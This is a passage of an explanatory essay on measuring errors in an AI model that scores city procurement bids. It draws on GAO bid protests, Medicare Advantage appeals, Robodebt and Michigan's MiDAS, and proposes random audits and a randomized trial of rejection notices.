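In the city's figures, successful and unsuccessful disputes both fell by half. If better explanations alone had prevented 40 disputes, nearly all of those should have been disputes the agency would have rejected.

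### Rules that could hide a model's errors

GAO's filing rules may be especially hard on a bidder who suspects a model misread its proposal. GAO dismisses protests that rest on speculation, usually before the agency has to hand over any records. It now proposes to require "credible allegations that are supported by evidence". A bidder who has seen only a score and a short summary may have no evidence of what the model did.

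Even a bidder who gets past this stage may not see enough of the record. Agencies have to produce only records relevant to the protest, and GAO doesn't usually require drafts. An agency might argue that a model's first answers are drafts and that the evaluators' signed report is the final record. At the Court of Federal Claims, a protester can begin with a short statement of its claim, and the agency must generally produce the complete procurement record. Disputes about AI may therefore be more likely to succeed there, even if the errors are the same.

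Congress has also considered making unsuccessful protesters pay. GAO advised against it in its July letter, warning that the risk of having to pay could discourage firms from protesting or even from bidding. It could especially harm small businesses, which file most protests. Lawyers at Covington & Burling report in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that the 2026 defense act included a "loser pays" provision for certain circumstances, although according to the outlet's own news story, the proposed bill contained no new protest measures. If such penalties take effect, a further fall in filings would be weak evidence of better decisions.

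Patton points out that an unsuccessful protest isn't necessarily frivolous. A bidder can have a reasonable argument and still lose, and GAO calls a protest frivolous only if it was filed in bad faith. An agency can't use its uphold rate to show that the disputes it rejected were frivolous, because the rate doesn't measure bidders' motives.

Winning a protest doesn't guarantee a remedy either. The Air Force told bidders for military satellite terminals that their equipment had to be certified when they submitted their proposals. It then chose a $180 million bid with a terminal that still needed recertification over ATP Gov's $300 million bid with a fully certified one. GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force reevaluate the bids or change its requirements and start again. ATP had filed too late to trigger an automatic stop to work on the contract, and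 the Air Force rejected both options, citing cost, delay and national security. It agreed to pay only the cost of the protest.

GAO concluded that ATP had received no effective relief, even though the case counts as a sustained protest. Contestability is the extent to which a person affected by a wrong decision can notice it, challenge it and have it corrected. ATP noticed and challenged the decision but did not get it corrected. The city's auditor should check what happened after each of the 20 upheld disputes, and separately count the firms that had their bids rescored, those that won the contract and those that received only an apology or their costs.

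GAO's report for fiscal 2026, published on November 23, 2026, records no case in which an agency failed to fully implement GAO's recommendations. But the year is hard to compare with earlier ones. GAO stopped handling protests for 43 days, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not funded it. It extended the deadlines of the 249 cases in progress by up to 43 days. Parts of the government also shut down from January 31 to February 3 and from February 14 to April 30, 2026. These closures could have postponed some protests and, by delaying contract awards, prevented others. An analyst would need to adjust for both effects before treating any change in filings as a trend.

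### Few disputes, many errors

Medicare Advantage plans show how much can remain unknown when few people appeal. Private insurers run these plans for people on Medicare, the US federal health program mainly for those over 65, and often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests for approval, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

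That amounts to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. If an overturned denial counts as an error, at least 9% of all denials were wrong. If every unappealed denial was also wrong, the figure would be 98%. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so applying the 80.7% reversal rate to the unappealed denials would be a mistake. But even if only one in five of those denials was wrong, insurers left about 730,000 errors uncorrected, nearly twice as many as they fixed.

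Some reversals may not reflect an error, for example if a doctor sent in a missing test result with the appeal. The rise in the appeal rate is ambiguous too. KFF reports that patients and doctors appealed only 7.5% of denials in 2019. Insurers may have made more mistakes since then, or more people may have learned that appeals usually succeed.

Australia's Robodebt scheme miscalculated welfare debts nationwide. The government took a recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded money back if the result didn't match what the person had reported every two weeks. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year, including the months when they correctly reported no income. Recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

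Some of them challenged their debts and won. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging income this way could not by itself prove a debt. The department neither appealed the ruling nor stopped the practice, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of it. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. The people who brought the early disputes had correctly identified the fault, but the department treated each dispute as an isolated case.

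Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS that looked for discrepancies in unemployment claims and could accuse people of fraud without any human review. It sent questions to online accounts that many claimants no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. People had 30 days to appeal, but some first heard of the accusation when the state began taking their wages or tax refunds. The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 93% of them. A low number of appeals during those two years would have been a sign that people hadn't seen the accusations.

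Reviewers could count these errors because the law determined whether someone owed a debt or had committed fraud. The city's reviewers can likewise count misread bids, but not wrongly chosen winners. Both cases suggest that the city should treat an upheld dispute like an error found in the random review and check its other bids for the same fault.

### Disputes written with AI

AI makes complaints easier to write, so it could increase the number of disputes even as the city's other obstacles reduce it. The federal figures show no obvious surge through fiscal 2025. Protests filed with GAO fell in both 2024 and 2025, as chatbots became more common, and the earlier rise in 2023 has a different explanation. The decline might still have been larger without AI-assisted protests. GAO's fee and evidence rules also make it a poor guide to a city that accepts complaints through a free web form.

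If firms file more disputes, the additional ones may still be valid. Suppose cheap AI tools raised the city's disputes from 40 to 80. If upheld disputes rose only from 20 to 22, the tools would mostly be generating weak complaints. If they rose from 20 to 38, the tools would be helping firms find and explain real errors. The second result would look like a decline in the model's accuracy even if its error rate hadn't changed.

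The auditor should compare disputes about contracts that the model scored with disputes about contracts that people scored. AI writing tools make complaints easier to write, so they should increase disputes about both. If disputes rise only for the model's contracts, either the model is making more errors or bidders trust it less, and a random review can help distinguish between the two. The auditor shouldn't rely on software that claims to detect AI-written text, because a firm may have used AI only to fix its grammar, and a complaint that a chatbot wrote can still identify a missed page.

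### Reviewing the bids that nobody disputed

The random review covers firms whether or not they complained, so the auditor can use its estimate of 144 errors to check the dispute process. The agency corrected 20 bids, or about 14% of that number. Given the review's margin of error, the true share could be from 8% to 25%, and even at the top of that range, three out of four errors went uncorrected.

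The two numbers must count the same kind of error. The reviewers counted any serious scoring error in a losing bid, and only about a third of those errors changed who won. If the agency upholds a dispute only when the error changed the result, comparing its 20 corrections with all 144 errors makes the dispute process look worse than it is. The auditor should also exclude successful disputes about points that the winner didn't earn, because the review of losing bids wasn't designed to find those errors.

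To tell whether errors have fallen since the agency began using the model, the auditor also needs a sample of bids from the previous year, judged by the same definition of error. Suppose evaluators find errors in 18 of 100 bids that the old panels scored and in 9 of 100 that the model scored. That drop would fit the agency's explanation, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the true rates were equal. To detect a fall from 18% to 9% reliably, the auditor would need about 220 bids from each year.

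If any of the nine firms with errors didn't file a dispute, the auditor can also ask them why. Felstiner and colleagues note that asking people about an injury can make them notice it, so the auditor should ask whether the firm saw anything wrong with its result before describing the error. A firm that had noticed nothing needs a clearer explanation. A firm that noticed but thought a dispute would annoy an important customer needs assurance that filing won't affect its next bid.

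### Testing the rejection notice

Interviews with nine firms can suggest what stops valid disputes, but an experiment can measure it. The agency randomly divides the year's 1,600 losing bidders into two groups of 800. One group gets the usual notice, which gives a total score and charges a fee to file a dispute. The other gets the score on each criterion, the reasons for it with page references to the bid, and a free one-page dispute form. Suppose this is the result:

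| | Usual notice | Reasons and free filing |
|---|---|---|
| Losing bidders | 800 | 800 |
| Disputes | 20 (2.5%) | 48 (6%) |
| Upheld | 10 | 24 |
| Rejected | 10 | 24 |

Because the notices were assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of errors. The fuller notice led to 28 more disputes, and the agency upheld 14 more in that group than in the other. Firms would not have filed these 14 valid challenges under the usual procedure. If the fuller notice had no effect, a split in upheld disputes as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur only about 2% of the time.

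If everyone received the fuller notice, the agency could expect about 28 more corrections a year (95% interval about 5 to 50), which would more than double the current number. Disputes would also rise, from 40 to 96, so an official who judged the model by its dispute count would wrongly conclude that it was doing much worse.

If the fuller notice had instead led to 48 disputes with only 12 upheld, it would mostly have encouraged weak challenges. If it had led to 12 disputes with 10 upheld, the explanations would have satisfied firms that had lost fairly without deterring many that had a good case. The agency could then treat the lower dispute count as good news, because the number of valid disputes would have held steady.

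The people deciding disputes shouldn't know which notice a firm received. They should also apply the same standard when the workload rises, since tired reviewers may reject more complaints or approve them without much thought. An independent reviewer would be better still, because an agency that judges its own mistakes can lower the uphold rate by refusing to admit them.

Many firms bid more than once. If the same firm received both notices, it would learn how to file free disputes and might complain that the difference was unfair. The agency should assign each firm to one notice for the whole year, and the auditor should treat the firm, not the bid, as the unit when calculating uncertainty. The intervals would then be somewhat wider than those above. When the trial ends, the agency can send the fuller notice to the half of the firms that didn't get it and give them a fresh chance to file,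 so that they aren't left worse off.

The trial introduces the reasons and the free filing together, so it can't show which one made the difference. Four groups of 400 could separate the effects, with one getting only the reasons, one only the free filing, one both and one neither. But at the rates above, even the group with both would have only about 12 upheld disputes, and the group with neither about five, so the agency would need several years of data, or partners in other cities, to tell the effects apart.

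The agency can also compare newcomers with incumbents. Suppose 11 of the 14 additional upheld disputes came from newcomers. Newcomers submitted fewer than half of the losing bids, so the old notice would appear to have suppressed their valid challenges more than incumbents'. The numbers are small, but the pattern would give the agency a reason to keep the fuller notice and continue counting.

The fuller notice has a weakness if the model that scored the bid also writes the reasons. A model that overlooked a safety plan can confidently write that the plan is missing, and the firm can check this claim against its bid. But the model can also cite "limited evidence of risk awareness", which may be persuasive yet too vague for the firm to dispute easily. Requiring page references makes vague criticism harder to write, and the random review can include checking whether the references are accurate.
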